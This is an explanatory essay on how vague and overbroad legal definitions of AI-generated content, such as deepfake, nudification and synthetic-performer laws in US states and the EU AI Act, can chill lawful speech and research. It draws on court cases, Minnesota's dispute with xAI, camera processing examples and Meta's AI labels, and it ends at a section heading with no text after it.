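# How vague legal definitions of AI-generated content chill lawful speech and research

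## Vagueness, overbreadth and chilling effects in law

Laws on AI-generated content restrict images, audio, video and text that software has produced or altered, or require their labeling or removal. Legislatures in the United States, the European Union and Asia have passed many of these laws, largely in response to fake sexual images, election deception and fraud. Each law needs a definition that separates what it covers from edited photographs, satire, film effects and research data, and the definitions differ a good deal. When a definition is unclear, people may give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear legal consequences, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

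A 2026 Minnesota statute that bans tools that "nudify" pictures of real people illustrates the difficulty. It covers a picture "altered or generated to depict an intimate part not depicted in an original" picture of an identifiable person, if the result is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the body part to be that person's. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a politician in a suit, and an image generator returns a picture of him as a shirtless strongman. One careful reader could conclude that the tool is illegal because the picture shows a bare chest that the original did not, while another could conclude that it is legal because the picture is an obvious joke.

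xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law in July 2026 and offered the strongman as an example of what it wrongly forbids. The state's reply, the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), contains two answers. The state's lawyers first call the image acceptable so long as nobody makes it with an automatic tool of the kind the law bans. They then write that the law exempts parody altogether, because nobody could reasonably take a parody for fact. On the first answer the image generator has broken the law; on the second it has not. The same lawyers count a fully clothed person redrawn in a Speedo as nudified, which few people would guess from the word. The law took effect on 1 August 2026. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a federal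 appeals court put it on hold on 2 October while the suit continues.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

American courts judge unclear laws under the constitutional guarantee of due process. A law is vague in this sense if ordinary people must guess what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they like. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) is the classic statement of both grounds.

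In April 1969 about 200 people demonstrated beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over the grievances of its Black students. Police arrested 40 of them, including Richard Grayned, who was fined $25 under an ordinance against willfully making any noise next to a school that "disturbs or tends to disturb the peace or good order" of a session. In Grayned's case, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the Supreme Court that vague laws violate due process for two reasons. People need a reasonable opportunity to know what is prohibited so that they can avoid it. Laws without explicit standards also leave basic policy choices to police officers, judges and juries, who settle them case by case and may do so with prejudice. Marshall added that when a vague law affects speech, its uncertain meaning leads citizens to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if the boundary were clearly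 marked.

Grayned still lost this part of his appeal, though the Court called the question close. Marshall wrote that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language". The words "tends to disturb" worried the justices, but Illinois's highest court had read similar words in a Chicago ordinance to require an imminent threat of violence, and the justices expected it to confine the Rockford ordinance to actual or imminent disruption. A narrow official reading that saves a law from being struck down is called a limiting construction. The city also had to prove that the noise caused the disruption and that the defendant made it willfully.

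In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law that required people who loiter or wander the streets to identify themselves to police. Officers had stopped or arrested Edward Lawson under the law about 15 times in less than two years. A state court had narrowed the law to require "credible and reliable" identification, but that standard was also unclear. The state's counsel told the Court that a jogger without papers might satisfy one officer by giving a name and address, while another officer might ask about the jogger's route. The Court considered the lack of minimal guidelines for police a more important defect than the lack of notice to citizens. An official who must decide whether a video is "deceptive" or an image "realistic" can be in much the same position as those officers.

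### Why speech laws need more precision

Courts tolerate less uncertainty when a law touches speech, which the First Amendment protects. The reasoning goes back to *NAACP v. Button* (1963). Virginia had widened its ban on soliciting legal business while lawyers for the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, were suing to desegregate the state's schools. Virginia's highest court read the ban as making it a crime to tell people that someone had violated their rights and refer them to a particular lawyer. The U.S. Supreme Court held that First Amendment freedoms need "breathing space" and that government may regulate near them "only with narrow specificity". The justices reasoned that the threat of punishment may deter people almost as much as punishment does, so it did not matter whether Virginia would ever prosecute. They also warned that a vague and broad statute invited selective use against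 an unpopular cause.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same idea in its first major case about speech on the internet, *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). The Communications Decency Act of 1996 threatened up to two years in prison for making "indecent" or "patently offensive" material available to minors online, but it did not define "indecent." The justices asked whether a speaker could be confident that a serious discussion of birth control, homosexuality or prison rape was lawful. The Act's vagueness especially concerned them because it regulated speech by its content and because its criminal penalties might silence people whose words were only arguably unlawful.

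The government answered that "patently offensive" came from the Court's own test for obscenity and so could not be vague. The Court replied that the obscenity test has three limits, and that one of them alone may be unclear even when the three together are not. In a footnote, it gave the example of "trunk", which by itself might mean luggage or the base of a tree but is clear in a three-part description of an elephant. The same reasoning applies to definitions of synthetic media, which typically combine how the content was made, how real it looks and what it might do to a viewer. If a legislature drops one of these elements, the others must make the definition clear without it.

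An agency can also create uncertainty by changing its policy. The Federal Communications Commission polices indecency on American television, and under its 2001 guidelines a key consideration was whether a broadcast dwelt on the offending material at length. In 2004, after the broadcasts at issue in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2012), the Commission decided that a single fleeting expletive could break the law. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, the justices ruled 8–0 that the broadcasters had not received fair notice, but they left the new policy in place. Agencies fill in many definitions of AI-generated content through guidelines, so the same risk exists there.

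### When uncertain words survive

Governments defending such laws also have good precedents. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's rule that shops needed a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Because the rule did not restrict protected speech, the shop challenging it had to show that it was vague in every application. The shop could not, because the rule plainly covered some of its stock, such as "roach clips" for smoking cannabis. The Court also explained that the vagueness test is looser for business regulation, since companies can read the rules beforehand and ask officials what they mean.

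The justices also relied on a mental state requirement, or scienter, which is the knowledge, recklessness or intent that a law requires before someone is liable. They read "marketed for use" to cover only retailers who meant to sell items for drug use. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* quotes the opinion's statement that such a requirement "may mitigate a law's vagueness", especially as to notice. People are less likely to break a law by accident if it applies only to those who know they are doing what it forbids. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes a scale on which review is stricter for criminal laws and laws that threaten constitutional rights, and looser for civil and economic laws and those with a mental state requirement. AI-content laws often have features that point toward both stricter and looser review. Minnesota's is a civil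 rule for technology businesses, but it controls pictures, and xAI complains that it makes providers liable without any mental state requirement.

The lack of a mental-state requirement counted against Chicago's gang-loitering ordinance, a criminal law, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chicago v. Morales* (1999). Such a requirement helped the government in two later speech cases, including *United States v. Williams* (2008). That case concerned a federal crime of offering or requesting material in a way that reflects the belief, or aims to make others believe, that it is child pornography. An appeals court had found the wording vague, but the Supreme Court reversed, reading "knowingly" to govern the whole offence and confining verbs such as "promotes" to offers and requests. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact the jury must find, not when that fact is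 merely hard to establish. Defenders of deepfake laws can use this distinction, because whether a defendant held a belief is a question of fact, while whether conduct is "annoying" is a matter of taste.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned the federal ban on knowingly giving "material support", including "training" and "expert advice or assistance", to foreign terrorist organisations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of a Kurdish militant group to use international law and petition the United Nations. The Court rejected their vagueness claim because the ban clearly covered this peaceful teaching, pointing to the definitions Congress had added and to the knowledge requirement. By six votes to three, it also rejected their free speech objection.

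A knowledge requirement or a limiting construction does not automatically save a vague law. The knowledge requirement has to apply to the uncertain element. The Communications Decency Act required senders to know that a minor would receive the message, but this did not clarify "indecent". A deepfake law that requires knowledge that a video is fake protects a person who shares it in good faith, but does not help a satirist determine what counts as "misleading". A limiting construction should come from someone with authority to give it. In *Button*, the justices refused a milder reading that Virginia's lawyers offered at oral argument because the state's highest court had already ruled otherwise. Minnesota's lawyers have acknowledged this problem by asking the federal court to send any doubt about "intimate part" to the Minnesota Supreme Court.

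### Vague laws and overbroad laws

An overbroad law forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may validly forbid, even if its wording is clear. Unlike California's vague demand for "credible and reliable" identification, the federal statute on depictions of animal cruelty that the Supreme Court struck down in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) was overbroad. It made it a crime to sell a picture or video of someone intentionally wounding or killing a living animal if the act was illegal where the sale took place. Readers could understand the wording, but it covered ordinary hunting videos sold in Washington, D.C., where hunting is illegal. An exception for works of serious value was too narrow to fix this. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the Court refused to uphold the law on that basis.

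Clearer wording cures a vague law, but an overbroad law must be narrowed, and clearer wording may only make its excessive reach easier to see. In *Hoffman Estates*, the justices imagined a state court reading the village's ordinance to ban all pipes. A seller of corncob pipes could then object to the ban, but not on the ground that it was vague.

Vagueness and overbreadth overlap in practice, because a court measuring a law's breadth counts the speech it might cover as well as the speech it clearly covers. In the Minnesota suit, for example, AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, an entry in a litigation tracker, lists overbreadth and content discrimination as xAI's legal theories, but not vagueness. Yet the parties cannot say how much protected speech the law covers until someone decides whether it covers the strongman. A decision that it does would remove the vagueness and strengthen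 xAI's overbreadth claim.

### Strict scrutiny and facial challenges

US courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech by its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would serve the interest as well. In *Reno*, the government had a strong interest in protecting children, but it had not shown why "tagging" indecent messages so parents could block them, or exempting work of artistic or educational value, would be less effective than a ban. Content-neutral laws face a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, which requires them to serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

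The choice of test can therefore decide a case, and the Minnesota Attorney General spends much of the brief on it. The state argues that the ban is content-neutral because it regulates a feature of a tool, and that it would survive strict scrutiny anyway. xAI does not dispute that the state's interest is compelling, but it points to narrower existing laws, such as Minnesota's deepfake statute and the federal Take It Down Act, which covers the publication of intimate images without consent. The state answers that those laws apply only after someone has made the image, so they do not prevent its creation. That is a serious argument when making the image is itself the injury, but it would be much weaker for a law on political satire, where most of the feared harm comes from deceiving an audience.

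An as-applied challenge contests one use of a law, usually against the challenger's own conduct, while a facial challenge asks a court to hold the law invalid in general. Facial challenges can reduce chilling effects because a court can strike down the law before anyone has to risk a penalty, though a plaintiff in federal court must still show an injury to have standing.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) made facial challenges harder. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms moderate posts, and the platforms' trade associations challenged both laws on their face. The Supreme Court set aside both appeals rulings because the parties and the lower courts had focused mostly on feeds such as Facebook's. A court must first determine everything a law covers, which here might include direct messages or payment services, and then decide which applications are unconstitutional.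 It can strike down the law on its face only if those applications are substantial in number relative to the plainly legitimate ones. Minnesota used this test against xAI, which had described harmless uses of its image generator without any evidence of how common they were compared with the illegal ones. The state also cited several appeals decisions since *Moody* in which challengers failed to meet this burden. xAI still won its injunction on appeal, but a lone satirist or a small research group would struggle to gather that kind of evidence.

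### Foreseeability in European law

European human rights law has a similar requirement. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on expression only if they are "prescribed by law", pursue a listed aim and are necessary in a democratic society. In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), which arose from an injunction against a newspaper article on the drug thalidomide, the European Court of Human Rights held that the first condition requires a law that people can find and that is precise enough for them to foresee, with legal advice if need be, the consequences of their actions. They need only be able to foresee these to a reasonable degree, since many laws unavoidably use terms whose meaning is a question of practice. The court found that the injunction met this condition but was not necessary in a democratic society. The necessity condition limits much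 of the same overreach as the overbreadth doctrine in the United States. The Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU, likewise requires that limits on rights be "provided for by law".

The Strasbourg court expects professionals, including publishers, to be better able to foresee how a law will apply because they can take legal advice. A company that makes image software will therefore find it harder than a private user to challenge an unclear definition. But the court has enforced the requirement that restrictions be foreseeable. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), it found that Turkish law gave no foreseeable basis for blocking all of Google Sites over one offending page, which also cut off the applicant's academic website.

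### The chilling effect

American judges have mostly presumed that unclear laws silence people. In *Reno*, the Supreme Court called the chilling effect of a vague content rule "obvious" and cited no measurement of it. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer's 1978 article, *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, explained the effect by starting from the fact that courts make mistakes. People whose speech is lawful may still lose in court, and they have to pay for a defence even if they win. Unclear wording makes a wrong verdict more likely and heavy penalties make it more harmful, so some lawful speakers will hold back.

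A speaker who weighs only expected gains and costs goes ahead when *b* > *q*(*c* + *pF*), where *b* is the gain from going ahead, *q* the chance of a lawsuit, *c* the cost of defending it, *p* the chance of wrongly losing and *F* the penalty. For example, a small company might be deciding whether its photo editor should handle beach pictures, a feature worth $500 to it. Assume a 2% chance of a suit, $50,000 in legal costs, a 10% chance of wrongly losing and a penalty of $500,000, the amount AI Challenge Watch gives for each violation of the Minnesota ban. The expected cost is $2,000, so the company switches the feature off. If the law were so clear that the company could never wrongly lose, the expected cost would be $1,000, still more than the feature is worth. A clearer definition therefore reduces the expected cost, but the part that comes from defending a suit stays the same unless suits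 also become rarer.

Switching the feature off is over-compliance, which means doing more than a law requires to avoid crossing an uncertain line. The shop in *Hoffman Estates* did this before its case began. When the owner asked which goods the new rule covered, the village attorney advised him to clear one section of the store "for his protection". The shop removed key chains, necklaces, earrings, mirrors and glove stretchers along with the water pipes, but the Court still upheld the rule.

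Schauer accepted deterrence as the aim of every law against harmful speech, but he argued that punishing lawful speech by mistake does more damage than letting some unlawful speech go unpunished. He concluded that legal rules should favour the speaker, much as criminal trials favour the accused. His argument depends mostly on this ranking of mistakes, which is easier to accept for a joke about a politician than for a fake sexual image. In February 2026, three women told Minnesota legislators what a friend they had trusted had done with tools that make such images. One testified that he had made pornographic pictures of more than 80 women, and that she had been afraid to leave her house for weeks. When a rule favours the maker of an image, its mistakes harm people like her.

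## How much AI makes content "AI-generated"

Speakers have to weigh these risks only if a law might cover their work, which depends on how the law defines its subject. Legislatures build these definitions from about eight elements: the technique used, how much the content was altered, how real it looks, whether it is false, whom it shows, what harm it may do, what the maker or distributor knew or intended, and which uses are exempt. Few laws include all eight, and some elements often appear in the ban or disclosure requirement instead of the definition.

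### The elements of a definition

Minnesota's 2023 election deepfake law, which is separate from the state's newer ban on nudification tools, uses most of these elements. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* defines a deepfake as a recording, image or photograph "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows speech or conduct by someone "who did not in fact engage in" it. This covers realism, falsity and the person shown. The production must also be "substantially dependent upon technical means" and not on another person's ability to impersonate the speaker, so the definition excludes a comedian who mimics the governor's voice. The ban also has a mental state requirement. It applies to people who share a deepfake without the depicted person's consent in set periods before a vote, if they know that it is a deepfake or recklessly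 disregard the possibility, and if they intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. The only exemption is for broadcasters that federal law requires to carry a candidate's material.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (AB 2839, 2024) focused more on harm, covering only content "reasonably likely" to damage a candidate's reputation or prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election. Because of that second harm, the law covered fake pictures of ballots and voting machines as well as of people. It exempted satire only if it carried a prescribed notice. A federal judge held the law unconstitutional in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court, E.D. California, 2025), but its wording is still useful for comparison.

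The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers far fewer people and far less content. It defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate picture of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from an authentic one. Publishing a forgery of an adult is a crime if the publisher acts knowingly and without consent, and either intends or causes harm. The ban does not cover pictures that are a matter of public concern, or good-faith disclosures for a legitimate medical, scientific or educational purpose.

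By contrast, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) makes advertisers disclose any "synthetic performer", meaning a digital asset intended to look like a human performance but not by any recognisable person. The duty took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies to advertisements containing such a performer, whether or not they mislead anyone, according to the law firm Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). An advertiser is liable only if it has "actual knowledge" of the performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts 'Synthetic Performer' Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026).

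### Technique and amount in seven laws

A photographer or film editor can tell from the technique and the amount of alteration a definition covers whether they need to read the rest of it. Three more laws can be compared on these two points. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024), or AB 2355, requires political committees to put a notice on advertisements generated or substantially altered by AI. Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024, codified as the Hawaii State Legislature's *Distribution of materially deceptive media; prohibited; penalties*, bans reckless distribution of deceptive advertisements about candidates in election years unless the advertisements carry a disclaimer. The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake in Article 3(60). *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024) quotes that definition and analyzes its parts.

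| Law | Technique | Amount of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota deepfake law (2023) | "technical means", as opposed to impersonation | Production "substantially dependent" on those means |
| California AB 2839 (2024, held unconstitutional 2025) | "intentionally digitally created or modified" | Leaves out "minor modifications" that do not "significantly change" contents or meaning |
| California AB 2355 (2024) | AI only | "entirely created", or "materially altered" so as to cause a "fundamentally different understanding" |
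| Hawaii Act 191 (2024) | Machine-learning techniques, "Artificial intelligence" or "Digital technology" | No threshold |
| Take It Down Act (2025) | Software, AI "or any other computer-generated or technological means" | No threshold: "adapting, modifying, manipulating, or altering" all count |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(60) (2024) | "AI-generated or manipulated" | No threshold in the definition, but toolmakers have exceptions for "standard editing" and for changes that are not substantial |
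| New York synthetic performer law (2025) | "generative artificial intelligence or a software algorithm" | No threshold: "created, reproduced, or modified" |

Only AB 2355 is clearly limited to AI. New York's term "software algorithm" describes practically any program, so it covers a computer-generated shopper in a supermarket advertisement whether an animator modeled the figure by conventional means or an image generator produced it. Hawaii lists particular kinds of machine learning, then AI, then "Digital technology", which is broad enough to make the rest of the list redundant.

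The Take It Down Act is equally broad, but its breadth does little damage. Pasting a woman's face onto a nude body by hand harms her about as much as using an AI tool to undress her in a photograph. The Act also covers only intimate pictures of real people, which excludes ordinary editing. A law on political advertising has no such limit, and nearly every political advertisement is digital.

The thresholds also depend on different things. Minnesota's "substantially" refers to how much the making of an image depended on technology, not how far the result departs from what happened. An untouched digital photograph depends entirely on technical means, so the word excludes almost nothing except impersonations by people. The two California bills base their thresholds on changes in meaning. AB 2839 gave examples of minor changes, such as adjusting an image's brightness or removing background noise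 from a recording.

California's legislators added the AB 2355 threshold late. The bill as introduced in February 2024 covered advertisements with any image, audio or video that AI had generated "in whole or in part". Under that wording, a candidate might have needed a notice for using AI to cover a power line with a patch of generated sky. The final text excludes immaterial alterations, "including a cosmetic adjustment, color edit, cropped image, or resized image". This helps, but the exclusion could cover every crop or only crops that change nothing important. Suppose an AI tool crops a photograph of a dinner for fifty guests until it shows only the candidate and a convicted fraudster. The advertisement needs no notice under the first reading, but probably does under the second.

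### Why the technique is a poor dividing line

A digital camera processes every photograph before anybody sees it. Meding and Sorge explain that most sensors record only red, green or blue at each pixel, so the camera estimates the missing colours. It then repairs faulty pixels, reduces random noise, corrects the dark corners and bent lines that lenses cause, and adjusts the colours for daylight or lamplight. It may also raise the contrast around edges to make the picture look sharper. Software can also combine several shots, either merging different exposures so that a dark street and a bright sky are both visible or joining overlapping frames into a panorama.

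A definition that includes any digitally "modified" image could cover every digital photograph unless its other elements exclude them. If the definition is limited to AI, whether a photograph is covered depends on how an engineer built the noise filter, which a photographer has no way of knowing. AI tools now also do work that photographers used to do by hand, such as removing sensor dust or blurring a background.

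Meding and Sorge's best-known example is the moon. In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos showed that some Samsung phones add lunar texture to a picture when the software recognises the moon in it, and Samsung soon confirmed that it used deep learning. Meding and Sorge conclude that such a picture is not in itself a deepfake, because it shows the actual moon, whose appearance does not change, and is closer to what people see than the raw recording is. But if the phone mistakes something else for the moon, as it did when the Reddit user photographed a computer screen, the added detail is false. Other objects in the frame can also mislead, because a viewer may assume that the camera captured them as sharply as the moon and think they are smooth when their detail is only missing. The same software can therefore produce an authentic photograph or a false one, depending on what is photographed.

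Best Take, a feature of Google's Pixel phones, is a harder case. It swaps faces between group photographs taken within ten seconds of each other, so that everyone is smiling with open eyes. The result shows a moment that never happened, although each smile did occur. Meding and Sorge expect that an average viewer would still call it authentic. But they add that a mood can change in ten seconds, and that a person may have stopped smiling while the others laughed at a joke that mocked that person. They conclude that the picture may well be a deepfake under the AI Act.

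Whether Google must then mark the picture depends on an exception. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that make AI systems, to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic output unless the system performs "an assistive function for standard editing". The Act defines neither "assistive function" nor "standard editing". Meding and Sorge reason that using AI cannot by itself make editing non-standard, because the exception would then be pointless. Nor can combining several shots, because panoramas do that too. But Best Take also deliberately changes a facial expression, and Google markets it as something special, so they doubt that the exception always protects it. A company that wrongly relies on the exception faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, who use AI systems, to disclose deepfakes,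 and it has no similar exception for editing. A professional photographer might therefore have to label a picture that the toolmaker did not have to mark. Regulators have since begun to address such edits in official guidance.

A test based on technique also misses deceptive content made without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Joe Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, edited to loop one moment and suggest inappropriate behaviour. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the company left the clip up, and the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its content decisions, agreed that Meta's policy on manipulated media did not apply because the editor had not used AI.

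Supporters of AI-specific laws can answer that AI has made convincing fakes so quick and cheap to produce that they need their own rule. California's legislators made this argument in AB 2839, citing the power to fake a picture of a candidate taking a bribe "in a few clicks". The argument is a good reason to legislate now, but a weaker reason to treat two equally deceptive clips differently.

Counting altered pixels does not work either. Meding and Sorge took a photograph and made two edited versions, one with a pistol added and one with slightly different brightness around the hand. They compared each version with the original using the root mean squared difference,

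*d* = √( Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² / *n* ),

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are matching red, green or blue values in the two pictures and *n* is the number of values compared. The result was 1.83 for both versions. By this measure, putting a gun in the picture is no greater a change than adjusting the light on a hand.

The experiment also bears on Article 50(2)'s exception for systems that do not "substantially alter" the input data "or the semantics thereof". Meding and Sorge read this to mean that leaving either one intact is enough, so the pistol would not need a mark because it changes so little data. But the exception may apply only if a system leaves both the data and the meaning substantially unchanged, just as someone who does not drink tea or coffee drinks neither. The pistol would then need a mark, but so might a filter that gives a whole photograph a warmer tone without changing what it shows. Meding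 and Sorge propose deleting the reference to data and keeping the one to meaning, which would sensibly require a mark for the pistol but not for the filter.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta had the same problem on Facebook and Instagram. After the Oversight Board recommended in the Biden case that it label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it, the company began applying a "Made with AI" label in May 2024. To find such content, it relied on "industry standard" signals that editing programs leave in a file when someone uses an AI tool.

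Photographers soon found the label on their own pictures. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests by the photography site PetaPixel in which using Photoshop's generative fill on only a "tiny speck" triggered the label. A photographer who retouched a real scene therefore got the same label as someone who generated a whole picture from a text prompt. In *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, published by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Meta acknowledges that the flagging of minor edits surprised many creators.

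PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reported that in July 2024 Meta renamed its label "AI info" but kept applying it to the same images. In September Meta began to label AI-created and AI-edited posts differently. According to its help page in early 2026, unpaid posts with a signal that AI created them carry a visible "AI info" label, while posts that AI only modified have the information in a menu. Users may also have to label photorealistic video and realistic audio that they made or altered digitally, with or without AI, but not images. A separate rule for advertisements covers images that generative AI created or "significantly edited", for instance by generating a background.

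The change spared photographers, but the distinction it relies on has little to do with deception. If someone uses an AI tool to add a pistol to a real photograph, the picture counts as modified and gets no visible "AI info" label, while a generated sunset does. A fake without a signal may get no label at all. Meta also has a "High Risk AI" label, which depends on a post's likely effect. The Oversight Board (2026) found that Meta should have applied it to a post that did not meet the threshold for removal but posed a material risk of misleading the public on an important matter at a critical time.

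Meta could correct its first label within months, and for the photographers affected, the label was an embarrassment. If California had enacted AB 2355 as introduced, campaigns that used lightly retouched pictures would have faced similar labeling, enforced by a state commission.

### Six items under four definitions

Suppose a political committee uses each of the following items in an advertisement shortly before an election, and each shows a real candidate who has not consented. The answers below cover only whether the item fits the definition, not intent, knowledge or whether a court has blocked the law.

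| Item | Minnesota (2023) | California AB 2355 | Hawaii Act 191 | EU Article 3(60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-exposure phone photo | No | No | No | Probably not |
| AI-sharpened news photo | Usually not | Unclear: "fundamentally" | Usually not | Unclear: "manipulated" |
| Hand-made composite | Yes | No, if no AI tool helped | Yes | Probably not |
| Labelled AI parody | No | Depends on "entirely" | Probably not | Unclear: "a person" |
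| Lip-synced translation | Unclear: "speech" | Unclear: "understanding" | Unclear: "speech" | Probably yes |
| Documentary reconstruction | Unclear: "such" | Usually yes, but "entirely" is unclear | Unclear: "conduct" | Probably yes |

Suppose a phone merges three exposures so that both a candidate's face and the sky behind her are visible. The picture meets the technical element in Minnesota and Hawaii, as any digital photograph would, but it is not false, because she really was standing there. In California, a viewer would understand the scene the same way with or without the merging, though the comparison may have to be hypothetical because the phone may never have saved an "unaltered version". In the EU, the phone has arguably "manipulated" the image, but the image does not falsely appear authentic. If the phone also swaps in a smile from another frame, the outcome in Minnesota and Hawaii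 depends on whether a smile is "conduct".

A press photograph shows the candidate taking something blurred from a property developer, and AI sharpening software turns the blur into an envelope. If it was an envelope, neither Minnesota's law nor Hawaii's covers the picture, because he did take one. If it was a menu, the picture shows something he did not do. California's rule on altered media has no falsity element. The test is whether the change gives viewers a "fundamentally different understanding", and replacing a smudge with an envelope might well do so. The committee could therefore need an AI notice on a true picture, though it could argue that sharpening is a "cosmetic adjustment". Cameras have long sharpened edges automatically, and the EU's term "manipulated" does not specify when sharpening makes a photo a deepfake.

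Suppose an editor, without using AI, cuts a candidate out of one photograph and places him at a table with a gangster in another. The laws of Minnesota and Hawaii cover this composite if it looks real. A public leaflet from the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), could easily mislead a campaign volunteer, because it describes deepfakes as media made with "tools powered by artificial intelligence", a limit that is not in the statute. California's law does not cover the composite, but if the editing program had used AI to find the outline of the candidate's body, it would be unclear whether AI or the editor "altered" the picture. The EU's phrase "AI-generated or manipulated" leaves open whether "AI" also applies to "manipulated", but this matters little in practice because the disclosure duty applies only to people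 who use an AI system.

In July 2024 the YouTuber Christopher Kohls published a video, labelled as a parody, in which an AI likeness of Vice President Kamala Harris said things she had never said. A federal appeals court held that his labelled videos are not deepfakes under Minnesota's law, according to *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Elon Musk shared the video without saying that it was a parody, and a Minnesota legislator reposted Musk's copy. The court found that the law arguably did cover her repost, so whether a video meets the definition can depend on how it is posted.

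Hawaii's requirement that a "reasonable viewer" believe the video should lead to a similar result. In California, the result depends on how Kohls made it. If AI "entirely created" a video, the law covers it only if it would falsely appear authentic, which a clear parody label should prevent. If AI altered real footage, the law covers it if the alteration changes how viewers understand it, even when everyone recognizes the parody. The EU definition requires only that the content would deceive "a person". Meding and Sorge cite the criticism that this is broader than an average-person standard, since a child may believe what an adult would not. The EU disclosure duty is lighter for satirical works, but only if they are "evidently" satirical.

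A candidate gives a speech in Spanish, and AI reproduces her voice in English and reshapes her lips to match. In Minnesota and Hawaii, the question is whether she engaged in the "speech" shown. She did if the word means her message, but not if it means the sounds she made. California's test of viewers' "understanding" raises a similar doubt, because viewers get the same message but also the false impression that she speaks English. The EU definition covers content that falsely appears "authentic or truthful". An accurate translation is truthful but is not an authentic recording, and the word "or" suggests that falsely appearing to be either is enough. New York's legislators anticipated the problem and exempted advertisements that use AI only for "language translation of a human performer".

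Suppose a documentary uses AI to generate a realistic scene of a private meeting that the candidate held in 1998, based on the minutes. Nobody recorded her gestures or exact words. Minnesota's law applies if she did not engage in "such speech or conduct", but it does not specify how closely a reconstruction must follow the facts. Hawaii's law is unclear in the same way. California requires a notice on a scene that AI "entirely created" if it would falsely appear authentic, however accurate the scene is. If the documentary adds a genuine recording of her voice from another occasion, it is less clear whether California requires a notice, because AI would no longer have created the whole scene and there would be no "unaltered version" to compare it with. The EU definition probably covers the scene because it would falsely appear authentic, and a serious documentary would struggle to qualify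 for the lighter duty that applies to "evidently" fictional works.

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer law on digital imitations of real people, exempts documentary, historical and biographical portrayals, "including some degree of fictionalization". Act 191, the 2024 law, has no such exemption, so the same reconstruction could be lawful under the newer law and still need a disclaimer under Act 191.

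## How regulators interpret labelling laws in the EU, Asia and California

Regulators usually interpret labelling laws before courts do. In the European Union and much of Asia, they publish their interpretations, sometimes before a law takes effect, and companies treat them as the working rules. This guidance gives companies more detail than the statute alone, but it also adds wording that they have to interpret.

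### The EU's duties for toolmakers and publishers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark the text, images, audio and video that their AI systems generate, and to make the mark detectable. Deployers must disclose deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear, and must also disclose AI-written or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Someone who makes a clip for private amusement is not a deployer, nor is a platform that only hosts it.

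Both duties can apply to one file. If an advertising agency generates a video of a celebrity praising a watch, the company that provides the video tool must mark the file, and the agency must also label the advertisement, because viewers cannot see the mark.

All of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, delayed one of them, giving providers of systems already on the market before that day until 2 December to begin marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Both dates have now passed. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, but an article that a chatbot drafted in July needs one if a news site published it in September without human review.

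The European Commission interprets the AI transparency obligations in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which it approved on 20 July, thirteen days before the obligations took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But national authorities will use them when deciding whom to investigate, and the size of the possible fines gives companies a strong reason to follow them. The maximum fine is a fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is higher, except for small companies, where it is whichever is lower.

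### Which edits need a mark

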